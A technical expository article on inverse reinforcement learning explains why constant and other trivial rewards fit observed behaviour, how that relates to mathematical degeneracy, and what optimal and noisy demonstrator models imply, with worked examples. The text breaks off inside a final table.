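# Trivial rewards and the non-uniqueness of learned reward functions

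## Inverse reinforcement learning and the two meanings of "degenerate"

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour in a known environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone specifies a reward function and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In the inverse problem, many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour equally well. If the observer assumes that the agent is exactly optimal, these normally include every constant reward, which gives the same amount whatever the agent does. Researchers call constant rewards trivial, and sometimes degenerate. Mathematicians use "degenerate" differently, to describe a set of solutions whose size changes at exceptional values of some parameter. Whether trivial rewards are related to this second meaning depends on what the observer sees.

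### States, actions and rewards

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of an agent acting in an uncertain environment. At each step, the agent is in one of finitely many states s, picks an action a, receives a reward r(s,a), and moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less. Some papers let the reward depend on the state alone, others on the next state as well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that dependence on the next state adds no generality in a fixed environment, because one can average the reward over the possible next states.

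A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value from a state s is the expected discounted total of the rewards it collects from there:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state.

To compare single actions one needs the action value

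Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V^π(s'),

where the sum runs over next states. This is the worth of taking a now and following π afterwards. A policy is optimal exactly when each action it uses has a Q value at least as high as every alternative in the same state. Optimality is thus a list of inequalities, and they can hold with room to spare or as ties.

Rawat and Rust (2026) note in the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that generically only one action attains the maximum in each state, so ties are unusual. "Generically" means for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, just as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is generically not one half.

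### The inverse problem and its history

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse question to the machine learning community, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the formulation that most later work starts from. The observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, sees a policy, assumes it is optimal, and tries to find the reward. Ng and Russell wanted to teach machines skills from an expert's example and to work out what natural systems are optimising. They preferred learning the reward to learning the policy because the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

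Researchers studied this question before it was called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In control theory, Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked for all the performance indices under which a given control law is optimal, and answered for linear systems with a quadratic loss and one control variable. A stable control law is optimal for such a loss only if its frequency response meets a certain condition, so some laws optimise no loss of this kind. In the 1970s economists took up related questions. Keeney and Raiffa studied one-off decisions, and Sargent studied firms' demand for labour over time. From 1987 John Rust built models of dynamic discrete choice, which researchers use to infer preferences from sequences of decisions, and in 2002 Magnac and Thesmar worked out what can be identified from such data. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and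 IRL*, proves that under standard assumptions these econometric models and a widely used noisy version of IRL are the same model. Economists attribute the randomness in people's choices to influences the observer cannot see, while the machine learning version gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly.

IRL leaves the reward undetermined even when the policy is known perfectly, so more data would not solve the problem. Cao and colleagues show that if the agent visits every state often enough, simple counting recovers its policy, because the share of visits to state s in which it chose action a converges to π(a|s). If it also tries every action often enough, the same method recovers the transition probabilities.

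### Ng and Russell's sense: many rewards, one policy

Ng and Russell called this difficulty "degeneracy" and defined it as the existence of a large set of rewards for which the observed policy is optimal. The simplest example is a reward that is zero everywhere. It gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. To avoid such solutions, Ng and Russell added a preference for rewards under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives.

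It is easy to produce other members. Cao and colleagues describe one recipe: if the agent has a unique best action in each state, give that action any positive reward and every other action zero. The agent then earns something at every step by doing what it did, and nothing at any step where it deviates. (This works as stated when the positive amounts are equal. With unequal amounts, an agent might give up a small reward now to reach a state with a larger one.)

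Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why behaviour may not identify a unique reward. A constant reward, which they call trivial, makes every behaviour optimal. Certain arithmetic operations, such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number, never change what an agent does. And a single environment may not distinguish two rewards that would lead to different behaviour in another. Only the last is a defect of the experiment, and they argue that a better choice of environments can fix it. A reward of zero everywhere remains a candidate after any number of experiments with an optimal agent, because it is consistent with anything the agent could do.

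Much of the literature now calls Russell's 1998 problem "ill-posed". *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses the term "feasible set" of rewards, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) uses "partial identifiability". The plainer term is "solution set", meaning all the reward functions consistent with the given data under a stated model of how the data arise. A reward is identifiable up to some kind of change if any two members of the solution set differ only by a change of that kind.

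This ambiguity matters once the environment changes, though not to someone who only wants to copy the agent in the same environment. Lazzati and Metelli stress that two rewards that fit the observed behaviour equally well may recommend different policies in a new environment. Economists make a similar point with the Lucas critique, which holds that people's decision rules shift when economic policy shifts, so a model fitted only to old behaviour will mispredict new behaviour. Rawat and Rust mention an example from Denmark, which had long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation in the rate, so researchers who wanted to predict the effect of a tax cut had to estimate what car owners valued.

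### The mathematical sense: a change of size

Mathematicians use "degenerate" differently. For nearly all parameter values, the solution set of a system of equations with parameters has the same dimension, or the same number of elements. Mathematicians call the few cases where the size differs, and the solution sets in those cases, degenerate.

The equation ax = b, with unknown x and parameters a and b, is a simple example of this. If a is not 0, there is exactly one solution, b/a. If a = 0 and b is not 0, there is none. If both are 0, every number is a solution. The pairs with a = 0 form a line in the plane of all pairs (a, b), and a line has no area, so having exactly one solution is the generic case. On that line, the solution set is either smaller or larger than in the generic case.

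When b = 0, x = 0 solves ax = 0 for every a, and mathematicians call it the trivial solution. If a ≠ 0, it is the only solution, as expected, and nothing about it is degenerate. If a = 0, the solution set degenerates by growing from a point to a line, and x = 0 is just one point on that line. "Trivial" therefore describes a solution, while "degenerate" describes a solution set at certain parameter values. The zero reward is much like x = 0 because it satisfies the optimality conditions for every environment and every policy.

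That does not quite settle the matter, because mathematics has no general definition of degeneracy, and each field defines the term to suit its needs. Mathematicians often use it for cases where a strict inequality becomes an equality. In a proper triangle, each side is shorter than the other two together. If one side is exactly as long as the other two together, the triangle flattens into a line segment, its dimension drops from two to one, and geometers call it degenerate. Being exceptional is not enough to make a case degenerate, since right triangles are just as exceptional among all triangles and geometers do not call them degenerate.

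Trivial rewards fit this sense of "degenerate" better than the sense illustrated by ax = b. The conditions for an optimal policy are inequalities between Q values, and under a constant reward they all become equalities. But in this sense, the word describes a particular reward at the edge of the solution set, and the set itself may be of ordinary size.

Ng and Russell's usage is closer to that of physicists, who call an energy level degenerate when several distinct quantum states share it. Degeneracy in physics usually comes from a symmetry, meaning a change to the system that leaves its energy the same, and rewards have a similar symmetry.

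### Potential shaping

Practitioners often add extra rewards to guide a learning agent, a technique called reward shaping, but these rewards can backfire. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a row of positions leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose a designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so an agent can gain 1 per round trip by moving back and forth forever, and has no reason to reach the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had the same problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded progress towards the goal without penalising movement away from it, and the bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

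The remedy is to charge for the way back what the way forward paid. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, made this exact. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward by

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s').

This is potential shaping with the potential Φ = −v. Along any path, the added terms telescope. The first step adds v(s₀) − γv(s₁), the second adds γv(s₁) − γ²v(s₂), and so on. Everything cancels except v(s₀) and a final term, −γᵗv(sₜ), which goes to zero as t grows. The value of every policy from state s therefore changes by the same amount, v(s), so the ranking of policies and the set of optimal ones stay the same.

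Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any transformation other than potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant can change the optimal policy in some environment. This result concerns transformations that preserve the optimal policy for every environment and every original reward. However, Cao and colleagues remark that for one environment and one observed policy, shaping does not produce all the rewards that fit.

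### Trivial rewards

A trivial reward is a reward under which every policy is optimal. Such rewards are exactly what potential shaping makes out of zero:

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s').

One direction is immediate because every policy has value 0 under the zero reward and therefore value v(s) after shaping. For the other direction, suppose every policy is optimal. Then all policies share one value function, v. Taking any action a in s and then following any policy must also have value v(s), so v(s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s'), which rearranges into the formula.

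Constant rewards are a special case. Setting v(s) = c/(1 − γ) in every state gives v − γv = c. Amin and Singh reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They write x for the advantage of the observed policy over some other action under a constant reward, show that x = γx, and conclude that x = 0 because γ is below 1. They call a constant "background" reward, which the agent collects whatever it does.

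This requires γ < 1, because the division by 1 − γ fails at γ = 1. It also requires a process that never ends. If the process stops at a terminal state after which no reward accrues, a bonus of 1 per step encourages the agent to delay the ending, and a penalty of 1 per step encourages it to hurry.

Most trivial rewards are not constant, and they need not look trivial at all. Take two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch, which do what their names suggest. Let γ = 0.9, v(A) = 1 and v(B) = 0. The formula gives four rewards:

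- staying in A pays 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1;
- switching from A to B pays 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1;
- staying in B pays 0 − 0.9 × 0 = 0;
- switching from B to A pays 0 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.9.

Someone reading this list would guess that the agent wants to leave A and dreads going back. In fact it has no preferences whatever. These are its four deterministic policies:

| In A | In B | Value from A | Value from B |
|---|---|---|---|
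| stay | stay | 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 | 0 |
| stay | switch | 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 | −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0 |
| switch | stay | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0 |
| switch | switch | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0 |

Every policy earns 1 starting from A and 0 starting from B, including policies that randomise, since they only mix actions of equal value. The reward of 1 for leaving A equals what the agent would have collected by staying there, given all at once.

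Any increase in the reward for staying in A breaks the tie. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.2, for example, staying there for ever is worth 2 and leaving is worth at most 1.81, so the agent strictly prefers to stay. Changing the environment can also break the tie. With the original four rewards and γ = 0.5, staying in A for ever is worth only 0.2 and leaving is worth 1. Under a constant reward, the agent would still be indifferent after that change. This is why Amin and Singh, who want rewards that behave alike in all environments, reserve "trivial" for constants. If the reward in this example may depend only on the state, as theirs does, the two classes coincide, because staying in A and switching from A can give the same reward only if v(A) = v(B), and then the reward is constant.

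With n states and k actions, a reward is a list of nk numbers. A trivial reward is determined by the n numbers v(s), and different choices of v give different rewards because v is the reward's value function. The trivial rewards therefore form an n-dimensional subspace of an nk-dimensional space. In the example, this is a plane in four dimensions. When k is at least 2, the subspace has measure zero, so a reward picked at random is almost never trivial.

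### What to ask of each kind of data

The inverse problem can now be set out like ax = b, with the reward as the unknown. The parameters are what the observer holds fixed while solving for the reward: the policy, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and, for some kinds of data, other quantities such as how noisily the agent chooses. For each kind of data, one can ask what the parameters are, what dimension the solution set usually has, at which parameter values that dimension changes, and whether only the trivial rewards remain there. If so, the solution set has collapsed. For rewards r(s,a), it then has at most n of the nk dimensions.

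## The rewards that fit an optimal policy

If an observer knows an agent's policy exactly and assumes it is optimal, the set of reward functions that fit the policy has a simple shape. Its dimension depends mainly on how many actions the agent does not use.

### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell characterised the set first for rewards that depend on the state alone. Label the actions so that the observed policy takes action a₁ in every state. Write R for the list of the n state rewards and Pₐ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a. As The Gradient reports, the policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

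(P_a₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 in every entry,

where I is the identity matrix. The value of the observed policy satisfies V = R + γP_a₁V, so V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, which is the right-hand part of the formula. The agent gets the same reward in its current state whatever it does, so actions differ only in where they lead. The condition therefore requires that a₁ lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that a leads to.

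When the reward depends only on the state, sometimes only constant rewards fit an optimal policy. Take the environment with states A and B again, and suppose the agent always stays where it is. Staying in A is optimal only if R(A) ≥ R(B), and staying in B is optimal only if R(B) ≥ R(A). The two rewards must therefore be equal, even though the agent never randomises. The restriction to state-only rewards causes this. If the reward can also depend on the action, a reward for staying put can explain the same agent.

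### The polytope of occupancy measures

For rewards r(s,a), it helps to describe a policy by where the agent spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy lists the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair:

μ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The expected discounted total reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, equals Σ r(s,a) μ(s,a). An optimal policy is one whose occupancy measure maximizes this sum.

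Not every list of shares is possible, because an agent has to arrive in a state before it can spend time there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard description. The shares are non-negative, and for every state s'

Σₐ μ(s',a) = (1 − γ) ν₀(s') + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) μ(s,a),

where ν₀(s') is the probability of starting in s' and the last sum runs over all pairs (s,a). The left side is the time spent in s'. The right side adds up the time due to starting there and the time due to arriving from elsewhere.

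These are n linear equations in nk unknowns, where k is the number of actions. Together with the requirement that no share be negative, they define a polytope, the analogue of a polygon in any number of dimensions. If at least one policy uses every state-action pair, which amounts to every state being reachable, the polytope has dimension nk − n. Its corners belong to deterministic policies. With γ = 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in A or B, the two-state environment has four corners:

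| Policy | Stay in A | Switch from A | Stay in B | Switch from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay in both | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| stay in A, switch from B | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| switch from A, stay in B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| switch in both | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

They are the corners of a flat quadrilateral in four-dimensional space. Randomised policies fill in its edges and its interior.

The earlier trivial reward assigns 0.1, 1, 0 and −0.9 to the four columns. Its total in the second row is 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.05, and the other rows have the same total. Any trivial reward has the same total at every point of the polytope, so as a vector it is perpendicular to the polytope.

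### Indifference minus deductions

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Theorem 4.5 describes all the rewards that fit a given occupancy measure. It also covers agents with safety constraints and agents with a bonus for randomising. Without either, the theorem reduces to this: a policy is optimal if and only if the reward has the form

r = u − Σ g(s,a) e(s,a), with every g(s,a) ≥ 0,

where u is a trivial reward, the sum runs over the pairs the agent never uses, and e(s,a) is the reward that pays 1 for the pair (s,a) and 0 for everything else. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write U for the n-dimensional space of trivial rewards. The deductions form a cone, which here means all the rewards one can reach from zero by moving any distance in the directions −e(s,a). So to build a fitting reward, start with one that leaves the agent indifferent between all policies, then lower the reward for things the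 agent never does, by any amounts.

It is easy to see that all these rewards fit. Every policy earns the same under u, and the deductions can only hurt policies that use the pairs in question, which the observed policy does not. To see that nothing else fits, suppose the policy is optimal for r and let v be the optimal value function. Define

g(s,a) = v(s) − r(s,a) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s').

This is the shortfall of a, the amount the agent loses by taking a once in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It is never negative, and it is zero for every action the agent uses. Rearranging the definition gives r in the required form, with u(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s').

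The shortfalls can all be zero, which leaves only the trivial reward u. Trivial rewards therefore belong to the solution set of every policy in every environment. The set is also unbounded, as Lazzati and Metelli stress, because one can add any trivial reward and increase any shortfall.

### Counting dimensions

When the agent visits every state, the dimension of the solution set is

n + (number of unused state-action pairs).

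The trivial rewards add n to the count, and each unused pair adds 1. Nothing is counted twice, because no non-zero trivial reward can be built from changes to unused pairs alone. A trivial reward built that way would be zero for everything the agent does, so the agent's value would be 0 in every state. Under a trivial reward, every policy has the same value function v, so v = 0 and the reward is zero everywhere.

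A deterministic policy leaves k − 1 actions unused in each of n states, so its solution set has dimension n + n(k − 1) = nk, the same as the full space of rewards. A policy that uses every action in every state has a solution set of dimension n. Each additional action a policy uses in a state reduces the dimension by one, because an optimal policy uses two actions in the same state only if their values are exactly equal.

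One state with three actions is enough to show every case. The reward is then three numbers, r₁, r₂ and r₃, and it is trivial exactly when all three are equal.

| Actions used | Condition on the reward | Solution set | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r₁ ≥ r₂ and r₁ ≥ r₃ | a wedge | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | r₁ = r₂ ≥ r₃ | a half-plane | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | r₁ = r₂ = r₃ | the line of constants | 1 |

An agent that always takes action 1 might have the reward (5, 3, 1), which is a constant 5, minus 2 for action 2 and minus 4 for action 3. It might also have (5, −100, 5) or (5, 5, 5).

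How often the agent takes each action makes no difference. An agent that splits its choices evenly between actions 1 and 2 has the same solution set as one that takes action 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and action 2 in the remaining one. Since an exactly optimal agent mixes only actions that are equally good, the proportions carry no information about the reward. (Entropy regularisation, a bonus for random action, changes this.)

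### States the agent never visits

The formula overcounts the dimensions if the agent never reaches some of the states. If the agent starts in A and always stays there, it leaves three of the four pairs unused, and the formula gives 2 + 3 = 5 dimensions in a space that has only four. The overlap arises because changing v(B) changes the trivial reward only for switching from A and for the two actions in B. The agent uses none of these, so the deductions already cover this change.

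The corrected dimension is nk − (used pairs − visited states). Each visited state in which the agent mixes q actions reduces the dimension by q − 1, and unvisited states do not reduce it. In the example, the dimension is 4 − (1 − 1) = 4.

Lazzati and Metelli describe the same set as the rewards for which the policy is optimal in the states it visits. What the agent would do in other states does not constrain the reward. Skalse and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the rewards in those states are still not arbitrary. If the unvisited states have high value, the rewards on the way into them must be low enough that the agent would not do better by going there. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, staying in A gives a reward of 0.1 per step, and staying in B gives 0.2. Staying in A is then worth 1 in total and B is worth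 at least 2, so the reward for switching from A to B must be at most 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8.

Unvisited states cannot cause the solution set to collapse to the trivial rewards. An agent that uses every action in every state it visits will eventually reach every reachable state, so an agent that misses one must leave some action unused in a state it visits. The solution set then contains more than the trivial rewards.

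### From rewards back to policies

For a fixed reward, the occupancy measures of the optimal policies always form a face of the polytope, which can be a corner, an edge, a higher-dimensional face, or the whole polytope. A generic reward has no ties, so the face is a single corner, and the agent has one optimal policy in the states it visits. Under a trivial reward, every policy is optimal, so the face is the whole polytope.

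The dimension of a face and the dimension of the cone of rewards that fit a policy in the face's interior always add up to nk, so the rewards that make a higher-dimensional face optimal form a lower-dimensional cone. With one state and three actions, nk is 3 and the polytope is a triangle. A corner has dimension 0 and its cone has dimension 3, an edge has dimension 1 and its cone has dimension 2, and the triangle itself has dimension 2 and its cone has dimension 1.

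Together, the cones of the deterministic policies fill the space of rewards. Neighbouring cones share a boundary where two actions tie, and all the cones meet in the space of trivial rewards. With three actions, the cones look like three slices of a round cake, with the constant rewards as its central axis.

Lazzati and Metelli proved that in some environments two deterministic policies have reward sets of different volume, measured within the cube of rewards between −1 and 1. If the four rewards in the two-state environment are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, and γ is still 0.9, staying in both states is optimal for only about 2.4% of draws. Switching in both is optimal for 30.4%, and each of the two policies that settle in one state for 33.6%. For staying in both to be optimal, the rewards for staying in A and B must be almost equal, because the agent would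 collect any difference between them again at every step. All four solution sets are nonetheless four-dimensional.

Collapse is an exceptional case for an optimal agent whose reward is drawn at random from a continuous distribution. With probability 1, the agent has a deterministic optimal policy, and the set of rewards that fit this policy has the full nk dimensions. Non-uniqueness of the kind Ng and Russell described is therefore the generic case. Collapse requires a policy that uses every action in every state, and such a policy is optimal only if the agent is indifferent between all actions.

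But if the policy is instead drawn at random from all the ways of assigning probabilities to actions, it will almost always give every action some positive probability, so only trivial rewards fit it. The problem is much like solving ax = 0 for x, where x must be 0 unless a = 0. Deterministic policies correspond to the case a = 0.

The first calculation is the right one for anyone who believes the agent is optimal, since on that assumption the policy comes from a reward. The second becomes relevant when that belief is slightly wrong. If a person in every state takes each clearly worse action once in a thousand times, their policy uses every action. An observer who knew this policy exactly and still assumed exact optimality would have to conclude that the person had no preference among the actions.

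### Requiring the optimal actions to match

The zero reward fits a deterministic agent only in a weak sense, since it fits every other agent equally well. In 2010 Melo, Lopes and Ferreira considered a stricter definition, under which a reward counts as a solution only if its optimal actions are exactly the actions the agent uses. This excludes the zero reward and all other trivial rewards, unless the agent uses every action in every state. The stricter definition replaces the shortfall condition g(s,a) ≥ 0 with g(s,a) > 0 for each state-action pair the agent doesn't use.

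They also showed that Ng and Russell's solution set is the closure of the stricter one, meaning the stricter set together with all limits of sequences in it. When the policy is known in every state, we can prove this by subtracting a small amount δ from any reward in Ng and Russell's set at each unused state-action pair. Every unused action is then strictly worse than the used ones, so the new reward meets the stricter definition, and it approaches the original reward as δ shrinks to zero. Conversely, a limit of rewards that satisfy the strict inequalities still satisfies the weak ones.

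For an agent that always takes action 1 of three, the rewards (1, 0, 0), (0.1, 0, 0) and (0.001, 0, 0) are all strict solutions. As the first entry shrinks to zero, the reward approaches (0, 0, 0), which is not a strict solution.

A trivial reward resembles the flattened triangle in being a limiting case, but this depends on the policy. If the agent uses every action, there are no strict inequalities to lose, and the stricter set consists of exactly the trivial rewards. For the agent that always takes action 1, a reward such as (5, 5, 1) is also a limiting case, but it is not trivial because action 3 is still worse. Taking the closure also does not change the dimension. For a deterministic policy, both sets have dimension nk, just as a disc is two-dimensional with or without its rim. The closure theorem therefore supports calling a trivial reward a degenerate member of a deterministic policy's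 solution set, but it gives no reason to call the set itself degenerate.

The stricter definition also assumes that an agent who is indifferent between options won't always choose the same one. But someone who likes tea and coffee equally may drink coffee every morning out of habit. An observer who applies the stricter definition will wrongly infer a preference for coffee and rule out indifference. Ng and Russell's definition allows indifference in this case, but it also allows it for every other agent, whatever that agent does.

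Skalse and colleagues reached an equivalent condition by asking which changes to a reward leave its optimal policies alone. Their Theorem 3.2 concerns a "maximally supportive" optimal policy, one that takes every optimal action with positive probability. Such a policy determines the reward up to what they call optimality-preserving transformations. A reward r₂ results from r₁ by such a transformation if there is a function Ψ of the state with

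r₂(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) Ψ(s') ≤ Ψ(s) for all s and a,

with equality exactly when a is optimal under r₁. (They let the reward depend on the next state as well, and average over it.) Ψ is the value function of the new reward, and the gap between the two sides is the new shortfall. Potential shaping leaves every shortfall as it was. An optimality-preserving transformation may change each positive shortfall to any other positive number, so it can turn (5, 3, 1) into (5, 4.9, −100).

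Under this definition every reward belongs to exactly one class, whereas Ng and Russell's sets for different policies overlap. There is one class for each way of choosing a non-empty set of optimal actions in every state, so there are (2ᵏ − 1)ⁿ classes. One of them always consists of exactly the trivial rewards. One state with three actions has seven classes: the three open wedges, the three half-planes between them without their edge, and the line of constants. The two-state environment has nine, one for each corner and edge of the quadrilateral and one for the quadrilateral as a whole.

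The choice of definition matters to someone who infers a reward to reproduce the agent's behaviour. Planning in the same environment with a reward from the stricter set gives back exactly the actions the agent uses, but planning with one from Ng and Russell's set is not guaranteed to. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate this by inferring all the rewards that fit an agent and then collecting every policy that is optimal for at least one of them. Because those rewards include the zero reward, the result is every possible policy, whichever agent one starts from.

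### Demonstrators who are not optimal

Real demonstrators make mistakes. To allow for this, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assign each demonstrator a number ε, an upper limit on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. A reward fits if, under it, no demonstrator falls short by more than their limit, so the solution set for several demonstrators is the intersection of their individual sets. To give ε a fixed scale, they consider only rewards whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1.

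This normalisation removes the zero reward but keeps the constant reward, which assigns 1/(nk) to every pair. Kim and colleagues call such rewards degenerate, meaning that they do not distinguish the demonstrators' behaviour from worse behaviour. Adding demonstrators cannot eliminate the constant reward, because all behaviour is optimal under it. Declaring limits that are too tight may rule out the true reward but not the constant one.

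The constant reward lies on the edge of a deterministic agent's solution set, but allowing for mistakes moves it away from the edges that the behaviour imposes. Consider again one state with three actions, and a demonstrator who takes each action a third of the time. If ε = 0, only (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) fits. If ε = 0.1, the demonstrator's average reward is still 1/3, but the best action's reward can be as high as about 0.433, so a small region around the constant reward also fits. This region is two-dimensional, the most that the normalisation allows. The same happens in any environment, because a reward close enough to constant makes every policy nearly optimal. As long as each of finitely many demonstrators has an ε above zero, the solution set has full dimension and cannot collapse to a single reward.

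Kim and colleagues show that adding a demonstrator is sure to shrink the set if the newcomer's ε is smaller than the share of time they spend on previously unused pairs, divided by the number of pairs already used. Suppose earlier demonstrators used ten pairs and the newcomer spends 30% of the time on others. A reward of 0.1 on each of the ten pairs and 0 elsewhere makes the earlier demonstrators optimal, with a score of 0.1. The newcomer scores only 0.07, so any declared ε below 0.03 rules this reward out.

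With enough demonstrators, the set of rewards can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would give, or even lie within it. One theorem guarantees this if some weighted average of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their declared limits are small. Another requires only that, for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit rules it out, even if none of the demonstrators is good. Neither result excludes the constant reward, because it belongs to the optimal demonstrator's set too.

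Kim and colleagues tested the coverage idea on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the loss that the learned reward assigned to the truly optimal policy fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method that treats mistakes as random noise, the loss fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. They chose the reward in the solution set that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy.

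They also discuss constraints that shrink the set itself. One penalises rewards under which actions that no demonstrator took are as good as the best ones, which is similar to the stricter definition of 2010. Another uses outside knowledge that one demonstrator is better than another by at least some positive margin. Every trivial reward scores the two equally, so this constraint excludes all trivial rewards.

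In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge solutions to arithmetic problems that require a chain of tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly but made wrong calls with the other four. The trained model preferred the correct solution to a nearly correct one in 70.2% of comparisons on average. The noise-based method scored 32.3%, and a constant reward would have scored 50%.

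## The rewards that fit noisy behaviour

Kim and colleagues' limit ε caps the total reward a demonstrator's mistakes can lose but does not describe those mistakes. Most models of noisy behaviour assume that mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, and they specify the exact ratio. How often the agent takes each action then becomes evidence about its reward, and a constant reward no longer fits every agent.

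### A bonus for randomness

In the standard model, called entropy regularisation, the agent receives a bonus at each step on top of its reward. The bonus is the temperature λ times the entropy of the agent's choice, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and log k if it takes all k actions equally often. The observer has to know λ, because they cannot distinguish its effect from that of the reward's scale by behaviour alone.

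For λ > 0 there is exactly one optimal policy, the softmax

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a')/λ),

where the sum runs over all actions a'. Here Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') as before, but the values now include future bonuses, and V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a')/λ). Every action has positive probability. With one state and rewards of 0 and 2 for two actions, the agent takes the better action 88% of the time at λ = 1 and 55% of the time at λ = 10.

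### One reward for every value function

Cao and colleagues describe all the rewards that fit such an agent. Their Theorem 1 concerns a policy that gives every action positive probability. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward has this policy as its optimal policy and v as its value function:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s').

Half of the proof is to show that every fitting reward has this form. Taking logarithms in the softmax gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing out Q and solving for r then gives the formula with v = V.

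It remains to check that any v one cares to choose really is the value function of the resulting reward. Let V be the true value function of that reward, and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ. Putting the reward into the equation for V gives

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ Σ P(s'|s,a) g(s')).

The right side averages over actions and next states, so it is at most exp(γM), where M is the largest value of g. At a state where g equals M, this gives M ≤ γM, so M ≤ 0 because γ is below 1. By the same argument, the smallest value of g is at least 0. So g is zero everywhere and V = v.

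Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with an earlier version of the result, for the economists' models of dynamic discrete choice.

The last two terms of the formula are an arbitrary trivial reward, so the solution set is the n-dimensional space of trivial rewards, shifted by λ log π. Cao and colleagues confirm the dimension by counting. A reward consists of nk numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves nk − n(k − 1) = n undetermined.

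For an exactly optimal agent, the dimension ranged from n to nk, depending on how many actions the agent left unused. Here it is n for every policy the model can produce, because the action frequencies now fix the shortfalls, which were free before. Suppose an agent with one state takes three actions 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and λ = 1. Its second action must be worse than its first by log 10 ≈ 2.30, and its third worse than its first by log 90 ≈ 4.50. The reward (5, 2.70, 0.50) therefore fits, as does the same reward plus any constant.

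### When a trivial reward still fits

If the reward is zero everywhere, the agent can collect only the entropy bonus, which it maximises by choosing actions uniformly at random. The zero reward therefore fits only an agent that takes each of the k actions with probability 1/k in every state. For that agent, λ log π is constant, and a constant reward is trivial, so the solution set is exactly the space of trivial rewards. For any other policy, the solution set is parallel to that space and does not intersect it.

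The problem is now like ax = b with a ≠ 0, and the uniform policy corresponds to b = 0, the only case with the trivial solution. The solution set then contains only trivial rewards, but it still has dimension n, so it is not degenerate in the mathematical sense. This is the correct result, since under this model an agent that behaves uniformly has no preferences.

### Picking one reward

A set of dimension n still leaves many rewards that look nothing alike. Take the environment with states A and B again, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and an agent that stays in A 80% of the time and chooses evenly in B. All four of these rewards fit it:

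| How v is chosen | Stay in A | Switch from A | Stay in B | Switch from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
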